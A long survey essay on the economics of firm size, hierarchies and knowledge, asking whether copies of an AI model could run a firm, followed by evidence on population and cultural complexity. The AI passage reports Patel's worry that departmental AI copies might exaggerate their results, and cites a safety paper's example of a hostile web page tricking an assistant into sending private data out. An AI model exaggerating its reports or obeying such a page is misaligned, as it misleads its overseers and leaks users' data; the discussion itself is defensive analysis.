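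The shape of the organisation has a considerable effect on its speed. If eight subordinates add five numbers each and one head then adds their eight subtotals, nine people take 13 steps. Eight managers can do the same work in eight steps if the top manager also adds five of the original numbers, then adds subtotals from three people. The first subtotal covers one person's numbers, the second two people's and the third four people's. Few companies are organised this way. Garicano and Prat note that a more familiar pyramid is best when new batches of data keep arriving and the aim is to process as many as possible.

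About a thousand managers can add 10,000 numbers in about 20 steps, compared with 10,000 steps for one manager. Hiring more managers can't reduce the delay below about 14 steps, because they still have to combine the subtotals in stages.

Schulte and Grüner then let the managers make mistakes. Their managers look for the best project by comparing two at a time, and sometimes throw out the better one. If that happens in one comparison in ten, their formula gives a lone manager a 22 per cent chance of finding the best of 40 projects, and eight managers in Radner's arrangement a 55 per cent chance. The eight do better because the best project never faces more than seven comparisons, while under a lone manager it may face 39.

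This is a rare case in which identical workers gain accuracy as well as speed by splitting a job. The gain in accuracy depends on the assumption that each manager can keep only one project in mind. A lone manager with a notepad could write down the winners of small groups, hold the same knockout tournament and choose just as accurately, but more slowly.

Radner's result holds for tasks in which the way items are grouped doesn't change the answer, such as finding a total or a maximum. Grouping can change the answer even for a median. The groups (1, 2, 9), (3, 4, 10) and (5, 6, 7) have medians of 2, 4 and 6, and the median of those is 4, but the median of all nine numbers is 5. Finding the conflict between the messages from Leeds and Osaka is even less like finding a total, because the conflict appears only when the two messages are read together. The model also assumes that a report takes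 no longer to read than one original item, which is true of a subtotal but usually not of a legal opinion.

### When the answer arrives too late

In Radner's basic model, the data stay the same while they are being added up, but real sales and prices change in the meantime. In *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) modelled organisations that have to make decisions continually, using recent data. A larger organisation benefits because its separate risks partly cancel out and because it can share information and costs, but it also has more data to process, which takes longer, so its decisions rely more on old information and less on recent information.

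Adding managers doesn't always remove the delay, because a manager reading a subordinate's report can't read today's figures at the same time. But delay doesn't always make large organisations inefficient. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* also shows that a firm can adapt its decision rules to the delay, for instance by using less data. Returns to scale are more likely to decrease when the capacity to process data is scarce than when the money to collect it is.

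In a related model of how a firm allocates resources, Van Zandt, in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, found that an organisation's size has a limit even if it delegates decisions. In a large enough hierarchy, information reaches the top too late for the head office to use it well enough to justify its cost. The faster the environment changes, the smaller the best hierarchy is. On this account, a firm selling salt could grow much larger than one selling fashion before its head office stopped being worth its cost.

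### Where to divide the information

Managers can save time by specialising in what they read. Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) assumed that absorbing a new message takes time, but less time for people who specialise in that kind of message. Someone who reads only insurance claims, for example, soon learns where to find the important details. If specialising saves more time than the extra communication takes, several people should work together in one firm. Part of this saving is the gain from practice that Smith described, so copies of an AI model benefit less from specialising.

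Jacques Crémer asked which units of a firm should share a division. Units in the same division can adjust to each other's surprises, but transfers between divisions have to be settled in advance. According to Garicano and Prat's account of his work, the best grouping makes those transfers as predictable as possible. A factory that sends an assembly plant 500 engines every week could safely be in a different division from the plant, but if the number varies between 100 and 900, the two should be in the same division.

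A practical test for any division of work, including one between AI agents, is therefore how little unexpected information has to pass between the parts. The test helps little in cases like Leeds and Osaka, where nobody foresees the connection.

Firms sometimes do better by dividing work less. In a model by Dessein and Santos, the firm has to adapt each task to local conditions and keep the tasks consistent with one another. When local conditions are very unpredictable, the firm should give each worker a broader job and accept the loss of specialised skill, because one person can change two connected tasks together without sending a message.

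### Questions that travel up

In Luis Garicano's 2000 model, which Garicano and Prat call a knowledge hierarchy, managers mostly answer questions. Some problems are common and others are rare. Training every worker to handle the rare ones would be expensive, so workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest up to managers.

Say that each worker meets one problem a day and can solve a share F of them. A team of n workers then passes up n·(1 − F) questions. The manager spends a fraction h of the day on each question, so the day is full when

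h·n·(1 − F) = 1

and the largest team that the manager can serve is

n = 1/(h·(1 − F))

If h is 0.1, each question takes 48 minutes of an eight-hour day, so the manager can deal with ten a day. That is enough for 100 workers if they solve 90 per cent of their problems themselves, or 1,000 workers if they solve 99 per cent. A span of 1,000 is far above those that researchers have measured in companies, but a lead agent with 999 helpers would have to operate at about that ratio.

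The manager's own knowledge does not appear in the formula, but it determines how many of the ten questions get a right answer. That can be valuable. If 100 workers solve 90 problems between them, a manager who knows everything brings the total to 100, while the same person would add about one as an ordinary worker. But the manager can contribute at most ten answers a day whether the team has 100 members or 1,000, and the larger team is possible because its workers know more.

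Suppose each of the company's 10,000 employees meets one problem a day, and that employees and managers at every level solve nine in ten of the problems that reach them. The employees pass up 1,000 questions a day, enough to occupy 100 managers at ten each. Those managers pass 100 questions to ten senior managers, who pass the last ten to the chief executive. The chief executive therefore deals with one in a thousand of the day's problems. Answering all 1,000 questions alone at the same rate would take the chief executive 100 working days, and finishing them in one eight-hour day would allow 29 seconds for each.

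In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg survey later research that uses such models to study wage inequality, firm growth and offshoring. They report that the first empirical studies have confirmed many of the main implications. Both helped develop the theory, so their review is sympathetic, and the literature is still young.

### Problems that nobody passes up

Workers in Garicano's model always recognise the problems they cannot solve and ask for help. Real workers sometimes guess, because they are overconfident or embarrassed to ask. Suppose each worker faces one problem a day and can solve 90 per cent of them, but asks about only half of the rest and guesses wrongly at the other half. Each then passes up 0.05 questions a day instead of 0.1, so a manager with time for ten questions can apparently serve 200 people instead of 100. Those 200 people also make ten unreported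 mistakes a day. A wide span of control can therefore be a sign of hidden errors as well as of a skilled workforce, and the manager's workload is the same in both cases.

The salesman in Leeds wouldn't ask anything, because a delivery date in March doesn't look like a problem to him. The formula covers only problems that the person who meets them can recognise, so it doesn't help with those that appear only when someone combines what two people know.

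Passing problems up a hierarchy also works only if they can be put in a rough order of difficulty, with people higher up able to solve what those below cannot. A dispute over a patented engine part may need both a lawyer and an engineer, neither of whom knows more than the other. Passing it up to a general manager who knows less than either would not help, so the two specialists have to talk directly.

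Radner's model also assumes that managers are honest. If each of eight divisions exaggerates its costs by 10 per cent, the total will be 10 per cent too high, however quickly and accurately the subtotals are added. The head could find the error only by going back to some of the original figures, which is the work that delegation was supposed to save. Random checks on a few divisions take much less work, and they would discourage exaggeration for the same reason that they discourage slacking.

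### Whether a cleverer manager needs fewer colleagues

Garicano's formula appears to support the claim that ability alone doesn't remove the need for other people, but a model by Geanakoplos and Milgrom suggests that high ability can reduce that need. In their model, managers divide resources among a firm's units and have to study each unit to learn its costs. The error in what a manager learns shrinks as ability multiplied by time grows, so a manager who is twice as able reaches the same accuracy in half the time. Garicano and Prat report that the best number of managers first rises with ability and then falls. The firm hires few managers when they are poor, because they aren't worth their wages, and few when they are excellent, because a small number can find nearly all the possible savings.

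The two models differ only in degree, over how much h, the time a manager takes to answer a question, depends on the manager's ability. Geanakoplos and Milgrom assume that ability saves time, while Garicano keeps knowledge and time separate. If a more able manager also answers faster, h falls and the team can grow.

Part of the limit probably doesn't depend on the manager's ability. Suppose that, of the 48 minutes each question takes, the worker needs ten to explain the situation and the manager needs 38 to work out an answer. A manager of unlimited ability, who saw the answer as soon as the worker finished, would still spend ten minutes on each question. That manager could answer 48 questions a day instead of ten and serve 480 workers instead of 100, but this is still fewer than one in twenty of the 10,000 employees. To serve more, the manager would have to take in explanations faster, or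 the workers would have to need less help.

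## Would a faster mind that can be copied escape the limit?

The manager of unlimited ability could serve only 480 workers because each question took ten minutes to explain. An AI manager could read a written explanation in seconds, and its owner could run a thousand copies of it. Economists have argued since 1920 over an older version of this idea, in which a government planning board would direct the whole economy.

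### The planner's sums

Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist, claimed that socialist planners could not use resources efficiently. Where the state owns every factory, nobody buys or sells machines, so machines have no market prices, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig explain in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). Planners then can't tell whether the steel for a new railway would be worth more in a shipyard. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself.

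Friedrich Hayek answered in 1945 that the board would lack the facts. Much of what matters in an economy is local and temporary, such as which lorry is about to leave half empty or which warehouse has spare stock. The people on the spot know these things, but often can't put all they know into words. Prices let other people act on this knowledge without having it themselves. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it.

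Lange returned to the subject in an essay published in 1967, after his death. He wrote that a computer could now solve the equations of an economy in less than a second, and that this made the market look like a calculating device from before the electronic age. This was too optimistic about the machines of the time. Solving n linear equations by the standard method takes about ⅔n³ operations, so a computer that did three million operations a second could solve about 165 equations in one second. But the arithmetic has since become feasible. A million equations, one per product, would take 11 minutes at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and modern supercomputers are faster than that. Ten million would take nearly eight days. Computing a real plan would be harder because it involves choosing between methods of production, and easier because most products use only a small fraction of the others as inputs.

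### Computing, collecting and telling the truth

A planner has to compute the plan, collect the facts that go into it, and get people to report those facts truthfully. More computing power largely removes the difficulty of computing the plan, but it helps with collecting facts only where they already exist in machine-readable form, such as till receipts. If Mises was right, some of the facts don't exist until people trade. For example, nobody knows what a factory's managers would pay for a machine until they have to choose between the machine and the money.

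More computing power helps least with dishonest reporting. Suppose 100 factories can each make 100 tractors a year, and each manager expects a target based on the capacity he reports. To be safe, every manager reports 80, and the country goes without 2,000 tractors however fast the computer adds up the reports. Software could compare each report with the factory's electricity use and steel deliveries and catch some of the managers. The rest would keep understating their capacity as long as honest reports brought them harder targets, a problem Soviet planners knew well.

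### Knowledge that can be written down

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI makes information easier both to collect and to process. Walmart's head office can use sales data to learn things about local customers that once only a shopkeeper knew. AI can also learn, from sources such as transcripts of experts' work, some of the skill that they never wrote down. Once knowledge is in a database or a model, headquarters can copy it at almost no cost.

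Their model describes a firm such as a café chain, with a headquarters and local managers. A manager who owns her café has a strong reason to study the neighbourhood's tastes, because she could still profit from what she learned if she fell out with the chain. If no one else can hold that knowledge, she should own the ovens too, since headquarters couldn't use them well without her. This is a formal version of Hayek's argument. If AI can transfer her knowledge to headquarters, the chain can own everything and coordinate its cafés.

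Suppose there are N cafés and headquarters can process information about K of them. Let g be how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates her café with others, and let s be the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could realise alone. If the cafés are alike, central ownership is certain to be better when

g > (N/K)·(1 + s·(N+1)/(N−1))

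With 100 cafés and s = 0.2, a headquarters that can process only ten of them needs g above 12, which is hardly plausible. If AI lets it process all 100, g only needs to exceed 1.2.

The result depends on an assumption that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves call "quite strong". They assume that coordination multiplies the value of effort by the same g, no matter which cafés headquarters combines or how many. Headquarters therefore gets the whole gain just by processing each café, without having to work out which ones affect each other. A hundred cafés form 4,950 pairs, and the difficulty in the Leeds and Osaka case was finding the one pair of messages that conflicted. The condition also depends on the ratio of N to K, so if AI lets the firm run ten times as many cafés, headquarters needs ten times the capacity to keep that ratio the same.

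The historical evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. These cases weaken Hayek's claim that such decisions have to stay with the person on the spot. But they don't show one mind directing a company, because Walmart's central managers divided the goods among themselves by category.

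Moving knowledge can also favour the local manager. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb points out that the unwritten knowledge in a franchise, such as knowledge of marketing and supply chains, is often held at headquarters, while a manual already covers many local decisions. AI could give a restaurant owner a large chain's forecasting skill and remove the reason to belong to one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move from headquarters to local managers, but expect centralisation where the parts of a business strongly affect each other.

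Written knowledge also goes out of date. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that this happens quickly in medicine, law and software, and that the cost of rewriting a firm's systems grows faster than the firm. On this view, AI will enlarge firms whose knowledge is stable and favour small firms where knowledge changes quickly.

### A company of copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the boldest case that AI escapes the limit. His January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* imagines a company in which every worker and manager is an AI as capable as a person. Patel says he is only 25 per cent sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

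His example is Google, whose human chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees and sees the company mostly through filtered reports. An AI version of Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, which would plan every product, review every change to the software and answer every customer. A "mega-Sundar" at the top would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learn through summaries, direct exchange of the model's internal states, or changes to its own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). Patel thinks it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing power for this one role.

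Copying would reduce several of the costs in earlier models. The firm would pay to train an expert once and could then run thousands. Copies that share the head's aims would have no reason to shirk or exaggerate, so the tractor problem would disappear inside the firm. They would also misunderstand each other less. In the simplified version of Williamson's model, losing slightly less at each handover made the best firm vastly larger, so even imperfect copies could let firms grow far beyond their present size.

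The copies might not stay honest if the firm rewarded its departments separately. Patel considers giving departments more money and computing power according to their results, which would give a copy that cared about its own department a motive to exaggerate those results. He also expects a worse problem of trust between the AI managers, who know everything about the firm, and the shareholders, who know almost nothing. He doubts that one firm would absorb the whole economy, because internal plans can drift away from what customers want, and profits and losses are an outside check on them. Mises thought planners would lack something close to this check.

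### A thousand copies have a thousand windows

Two copies of a model start out identical, but they know different things once one reads the mail from Leeds and the other reads the mail from Osaka. Because the copies have the same judgement, the one reading the Leeds mail knows what the head would think of a message if the head had read only that mail. But if the news that a part will fail its tests is only in the Osaka mail, this copy still doesn't know it.

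If a thousand copies each read a million tokens and report back in a thousand, their reports exactly fill another million-token window, and the head sees one token for every thousand the copies read. If the firm adds another such level, it has a million copies at the bottom, and the head sees one token for every million they read. A larger budget doesn't change this. At the listed input price of Claude Fable 5.2, $100 billion would fill a million-token window about 12 billion times, but each window would still hold only a million tokens.

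Speed doesn't automatically help either, because the workers become faster too. The chief executive of the company with 10,000 employees needed 174 working days to read what they wrote in one. If AI that reads and writes a hundred times as fast replaced everyone, the staff would produce two billion words a day and the head would read 11.5 million, so reading one day's output would still take 174 days. This is probably too pessimistic, since models can usually read faster than they write, and many of the extra words would be working notes that nobody else needs. Human customers would also still send messages at their old pace. A faster head gains a great deal when the activity it has to follow stays slow, but much less when most of that activity comes from its own copies.

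For some tasks, copying solves the problem. Radner's managers could add up any quantity of figures quickly if there were enough managers, and copying could supply them. They would still have to combine the subtotals in stages, but each stage might take a fraction of a second. The limit remains for tasks where one mind has to see particular details together.

Patel's best answer to this is merging. If the head can learn from what its copies have read, rather than only receive their reports, the size of its window matters less, because a model's weights hold far more than its window does. Twenty-seven million tokens a day is very little compared with what a model reads in training. But the head would have to reliably learn facts that appear only once, such as a delivery date in a single message, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite 2023 research in which language models struggled to learn rare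 facts. Newer models may do better. The head would also have to learn the date before the delivery was due, and at present months pass between a model's training cutoff and its release.

### AI as a worker and as a solver of hard problems

Patel's company has no people in it, but *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models firms that employ both people and AI. The economic model adds AI to Garicano's knowledge hierarchies. Ide and Talamàs call whoever answers the workers' questions a solver. They assume that every AI agent has the same knowledge and that computing power is plentiful compared with human time.

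If the AI can solve about the same problems as the people who used to be workers, it takes over routine work. The best human solvers switch to supervising it, and some former workers become solvers for the remaining workers. Firms become smaller, less productive and less decentralised. If the AI can instead solve the same problems as the people who used to be solvers, it gives workers cheap answers to hard questions, and the least knowledgeable human solvers move to routine work. Firms become larger, more productive and more decentralised.

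The effect on spans of control depends on the manager. In one of their numerical examples, people's knowledge is spread evenly between none and complete, and each question takes up half of a solver's time. Their equations imply that the best solver has a team of about 8.5 people before AI arrives. With AI workers that can solve 42.5 per cent of problems, the same person supervises only 3.5 of them, because they ask more questions than the excellent human workers they replaced. With AI workers that can solve 85 per cent, the team grows to 13. With the less capable AI, the solvers who used to help the weakest workers get larger teams. With the more capable AI, those people are no longer solvers, but everyone who remains a solver gets a larger team.

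*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models AI as an assistant to workers and also finds no simple rule. When AI speeds up work moderately, spans widen and then narrow as the assistance improves, but when it speeds up work a great deal, spans keep widening.

Ide and Talamàs offer little direct evidence for these predictions. They cite a study in which junior investment bankers lost contact with senior partners as AI took over junior tasks, and a survey in which lawyers said AI had freed junior colleagues for harder work. Both fit the predictions for the less knowledgeable AI, but neither measured the size of firms or spans.

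No firm in the model employs AI both as workers and as solvers, because an AI solver can't answer any question that an AI worker with the same knowledge couldn't. A company of identical copies, like Patel's, would therefore have no use for this kind of hierarchy. But knowledge in the model means the ability to solve a problem once someone has stated it. The model leaves out differences in what copies have read, which are the main reason one copy would have to report to another, so we can't use it to work out how much reporting a company of copies would need. Ide and Talamàs also find that AI models of unequal ability can coexist if the weaker ones are much cheaper to run, in which case a cheap model would again have a reason to ask an expensive one for help.

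### Small agents by choice

Some researchers doubt that AI development naturally leads to a single all-seeing system. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that AI could reach very high ability as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Even the work of improving AI could be divided this way, so no single agent would have to do everything.

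Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues go further in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* and recommend limiting each agent on purpose. For example, an office assistant should not be able to read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages to outsiders all at once, because a hostile web page could trick it into sending the data out. Splitting these powers among agents makes this theft harder and creates messages between them that a person can inspect.

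This argument is about safety and would hold even if one agent could do the whole job, so it gives little support to the claim that large tasks exceed a single mind. Hyland and colleagues concede that the overhead of dividing work can outweigh the benefits, and that a single agent may do better on a task that needs a unified context. They also warn that the agent coordinating the others could become "the new monolith" if it has unrestricted information and authority, so they would give it narrow powers and subject it to independent checks. But a coordinator with less information is less likely to notice when work in one part conflicts with work in another.

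### Does a company of copies count as one agent?

Part of the dispute is about what "a single agent" means. If a thousand copies of one model run a company, people who count agents by their weights and aims will say that one agent runs it, while people who count context windows will say that a thousand do. The two groups could still agree about which copy read what, how much information the copies exchanged, and whether any of them noticed the delivery date. Patel writes that such a firm could run as "the product of a single mind", but his own description includes specialised copies, managers and a head, which is a division of labour in any ordinary sense.

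The main disagreement is over how hard it is to pass information. Sending it is already easy, but taking it in is harder because whatever the head receives occupies its context window or has to go into its weights. Exchanging internal states instead of words might pack more into the same space, though nobody knows how much. Patel himself suggests in a footnote that words may be worth keeping, because having to be brief forces the sender to work out what matters. The sender also has to know what the receiver needs, and the copy in Leeds can't know that without some of the information from Osaka.

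In Becker and Murphy's formula, lower coordination costs favour larger teams. With the figures used earlier for identical copies, cutting the level of coordination cost by nine tenths raises the best team size from two to about 28. If Patel is right about this cost, AI firms should divide their work among more agents than human firms do. A lone agent would have the advantage if passing information between agents remained difficult and one context window, with the help of a good search tool, could hold most of what the task needs.

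## Historical and statistical evidence: population, specialisation and knowledge

### What the claim about civilisation could mean

People often say that civilisation rests on the division of labour. They may mean that dividing work caused the first cities and states, or that cities and states could not have lasted without it. They may also be defining civilised societies as ones with many specialists, in which case no evidence could count against the claim.

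V. Gordon Childe, the archaeologist who named the "urban revolution", argued in a 1950 essay that divided labour resulted from a farming surplus. Farmers in places such as Mesopotamia began to grow more than they ate, and temples and kings collected the surplus to feed smiths, merchants, scribes and priests, who grew nothing. In his account, cities could not have survived without this division of labour. But Childe also made full-time specialists one of his ten criteria for a city, so their presence in the places he called cities proves little.

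Later discoveries have complicated this sequence. Around 9500 BC, hunter-gatherers put up carved pillars weighing several tonnes at Göbekli Tepe in Turkey, so large joint projects did not require a farm surplus. Around 4000 BC, some settlements of the Trypillia culture in Ukraine covered about 300 hectares, yet archaeologists have found few signs of kings or full-time craftsmen there. They disagree about how many people lived there at once.

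A surplus may not be enough to create a state either. The economists Mayshar, Moav and Pascali argued in 2022 that states grew where rulers could easily tax the crop. Grain is easy to tax because it ripens all at once and keeps for months, whereas cassava rots within days of being dug up. Across the societies they compared, growing cereals was correlated with having more levels of government, but fertile land alone was not.

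Divided work can also persist for reasons other than usefulness. In *Inefficiencies in the division of labour in human societies*, Diehl and Preisendörfer accept that efficiency matters but argue that social norms and power also affect who does what, for example in housework. Specialisation does not always increase, either. Since the 1980s carmakers have given assembly workers broader jobs, partly because so many were quitting or missing work.

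The claim that cities need divided labour is therefore better supported than the claim that divided labour created them. But cities might need specialists only because practice makes people faster, not because the work as a whole is too much for one mind. Research on population and knowledge bears more directly on which reason is right.

### How an island could lose a skill

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. The Tasmanians had also stopped making some tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one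 for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none after about 3,500 years ago.

Henrich explains this with a model of imperfect copying. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount α (alpha). Results vary, and β (beta) measures by how much, so a few learners end up better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment. The next generation copies the best of them. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

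Δz = −α + β·(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The skill improves only if N is larger than

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The threshold is about 620 learners for a skill whose α is seven times β, and about 1,700 for a harder skill whose α is eight times β. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians and leaves out children, the old, and whichever sex did not practise the skill, which gives 800 to 1,000 learners. A group of that size would keep improving the easier skill while slowly losing the harder one. This fits the stone tools, which became finer during the same period.

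Everyone in this model practises the same skill, with no division of labour, and extra people help only because one of them may be exceptionally good at it. If copying were perfect, as it is when a company copies an AI model, α and β would both be zero and the average skill would never change, however large N was.

Henrich argues that a harsh climate doesn't explain Tasmania's plain toolkit by comparing the island with Tierra del Fuego, which is further south and had similar prey. People there made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison weakens the climate explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of population, because the two places differ in many other ways.

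### Objections to the Tasmanian case

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that a shrinking pool of learners does not explain which skills the Tasmanians lost. Bone points are the only artefact they are known to have stopped making, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians still wove baskets and built seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If having fewer learners had caused the loss, the Tasmanians should have stopped making canoes before they stopped making bone points.

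This seems to me a serious objection

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues leave a detailed answer about Tasmania for a separate paper, but they point out that a tool can depend on several skills. People who forget how to make bowstrings, for example, have no use for arrows, however well they make them. Henrich had suggested a similar link in Tasmania between the lost bone tools and the warm clothing they were probably used to make.

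The model also assumes that people copy the most skilled person. Vaesen and colleagues argue that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that population size has no effect if they learn from nobody else. Henrich's original paper covers a mixture, in which learners copy the most skilled person a share p of the time and their parents otherwise. This multiplies the right-hand side of the equation by p, so unless p is exactly zero, population size still has an effect and the threshold stays the same, though skills change more slowly.

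Field studies suggest that people don't learn skills only from their parents. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, most people say they learned their skills from a parent, but the same study reports that young men learn to hunt elephants from great hunters. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) raises a different objection, that the model works only if some people have implausibly high levels of skill.

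### Tool kits on islands and in hunting bands

Islands suit a statistical test because the sea limits contact between them. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool and their working parts. The science writer Matt Ridley gives the examples of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which has one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever, which has 16.

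Among ten Pacific island populations, larger ones tended to have more kinds of tool and more complicated ones. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71, so a population 250 times as large had less than six times as many kinds of tool. There were also exceptions to the trend: the Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and 19 kinds of tool, but Yap had 43 kinds with fewer than 5,000 people. With only ten cases, one or two unusual islands can change the result a lot, and *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* disputes that the Pacific data support Henrich's model at all.

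A larger sample, of farmers and herders, supports the same conclusion. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools among 40 small-scale groups, and 39 per cent in the number of parts. The risk of running out of food made no clear difference.

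Population size explains the tools of hunter-gatherers less well. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Only the Pacific study and the one on farmers and herders supported population size. Four of the other six linked complicated tools to environmental risk alone. Perhaps people who could starve after one failed hunt put more effort into making their hunting tools.

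Henrich and colleagues reject this count because, they say, it includes several studies that use much the same data and one that tests nothing. Their main objection is that the studies measured the wrong population. The theory depends on how many people share ideas, but one study treated the Hupa, Yurok and Karok of California as separate populations, although they traded with one another and used the same shell money. The headcounts are also doubtful. The source behind most of the negative results gives 360 people for the North Foothills Yokuts, while another gives 3,900.

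Errors of that size could easily hide a real relationship, so the negative results are weaker evidence than the tally of six to two suggests. But they don't support the theory either, and it is hard to test if its supporters can blame every failure on unmeasured contact. To test it, they would have to say beforehand which groups share ideas.

### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of unknown contact. *Bigger groups make better tools*, from Science News Explores, describes one in which Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. Over 15 rounds, players could make a simple arrowhead or a fishing net, which was harder to make but earned more. They first watched demonstrations of both, and could then see how well others in their group were doing and copy them.

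| Players in group | Groups | Groups making only arrowheads at the end | Number expected if players act independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

The last column is calculated from an estimate in *Derex et al. reply* (Derex 2014) that a player on his own would have an 80 per cent chance of ending up with the arrowhead. The chance that both members of a pair do so is then 0.8², or 64 per cent, and the chance that all 16 members of a large group do so is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3 per cent. The observed numbers are close to these. Large groups kept the net mainly because they had more members, any one of whom could keep it.

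Andersson and Read reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that larger groups performed worse. Derex replied that their method wrongly treats players in the same group as independent. In his own analysis, the share of players making nets rose with group size, but the rise could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). The experiment is therefore good evidence that a large group is less likely to lose a skill, but poor evidence that its members are individually more skilled.

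Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it helps to have more people to copy from. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found a benefit in a study of 80 participants solving jigsaw puzzles. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants making paper planes improved from one generation to the next when they saw one earlier maker's work, but not when they saw the work of two or four, even though the larger groups produced better planes to copy. An exploratory analysis suggests that the extra planes overloaded people's working memory. If so, limited attention cancelled out the benefit of more information.

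### More people to learn from, or people who know different things

A larger population can know more either because learners have more people to copy or because its members know different things. Only the second is division of labour, and the studies of tool kits cannot separate the two effects. Vaesen and colleagues note that larger societies usually have more specialists, and that neither of the two supportive studies controlled for the number of specialists.

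Suppose each person in a village of 100 can master 20 skills. If everyone learns the same 20, the village has 20 skills, each known by 100 people. If the villagers split into ten equal groups that each learn a different 20, the village has 200 skills, each known by only ten people. In Henrich's equation, reducing the learners of a skill from 100 to ten lowers the change in average skill per generation by β·ln 10, or about 2.3β. Specialists keep their skills only if full-time practice makes up for this reduction.

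A technique can be lost when only a few specialists know it. In the Levant, in the fifth and again in the third millennium BC, a few specialist potters made vessels on a wheel for the elite. Their method was more efficient than the usual hand-building, but it disappeared when the elites fell. It lasted only after many more potters had learned it.

Henrich and colleagues think the two processes reinforce each other. As skills accumulate, they eventually become too much for one person to learn, and people specialise as "a solution to limits imposed by our cognitive capacity". They suggest that this began with couples, in which the man and the woman learned different things. This is very close to the argument about limited minds, but they offer it as a theory and do not test it.

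Differences between people can be useful even when everyone works on the same problem. Electronic Specifier's *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology* reports an experiment by Derex and Boyd in which players developed a virtual medicine by improving earlier versions or combining them. Partly connected groups made more progress than groups in which everyone could see everyone else's work. Players who saw everything tended to settle on the same approach, and then had little left to combine.

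### Occupations in cities

Cities provide a more direct measure of divided work, because governments count occupations. Bettencourt, Samaniego and Youn (2014) used these counts for American metropolitan areas and found that larger ones have more distinct occupations, which is consistent with Smith's point about the size of the market. The raw count levels off in the largest cities, partly because the official list has only several hundred entries. Lawyers, for example, count as one occupation even if they have split into dozens of specialities.

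To get around this, they looked at how workers are spread between common and rare occupations. The pattern was much the same in every city, so they could estimate how many occupations an endlessly detailed list would contain. By that estimate, the number of occupations keeps growing as population grows, but more slowly. A larger city therefore has both more kinds of specialist and more people in the average speciality, as with the paediatricians in Becker and Murphy's example.

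In a 2007 study by Bettencourt and colleagues, the number of new patents in a city rose roughly as population to the power 1.27, so a city twice as large had about 2.4 times as many. Henrich and colleagues cite this as support for their theory, but concede that a full explanation has to involve specialisation. Both studies compare existing cities, and ambitious specialists move to large ones, so some of the difference may come from who chooses to live there.

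### The burden of knowledge

The closest historical test of the argument about limited minds concerns inventors. The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) reasoned that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add to it. People can respond by studying longer or learning a narrower field, and those with narrower knowledge need more partners.

Suppose a field takes ten years to learn and students spend ten years on it. If the field doubles in size and students spend 12 years on it, each learns 60 per cent of it. An invention that draws on the whole field then needs at least two people.

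Jones tested this on American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The chance of an inventor switching fields between patents fell by about 6 per cent per decade, and the average team grew by about 17 per cent per decade. Fields with more prior knowledge had larger teams and narrower specialists, but their inventors did not start later. Jones's model also predicts this, because people choosing a career would avoid a field that required extra years of study for no extra reward.

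In a separate study, Jones found that Nobel prize winners and famous inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning.

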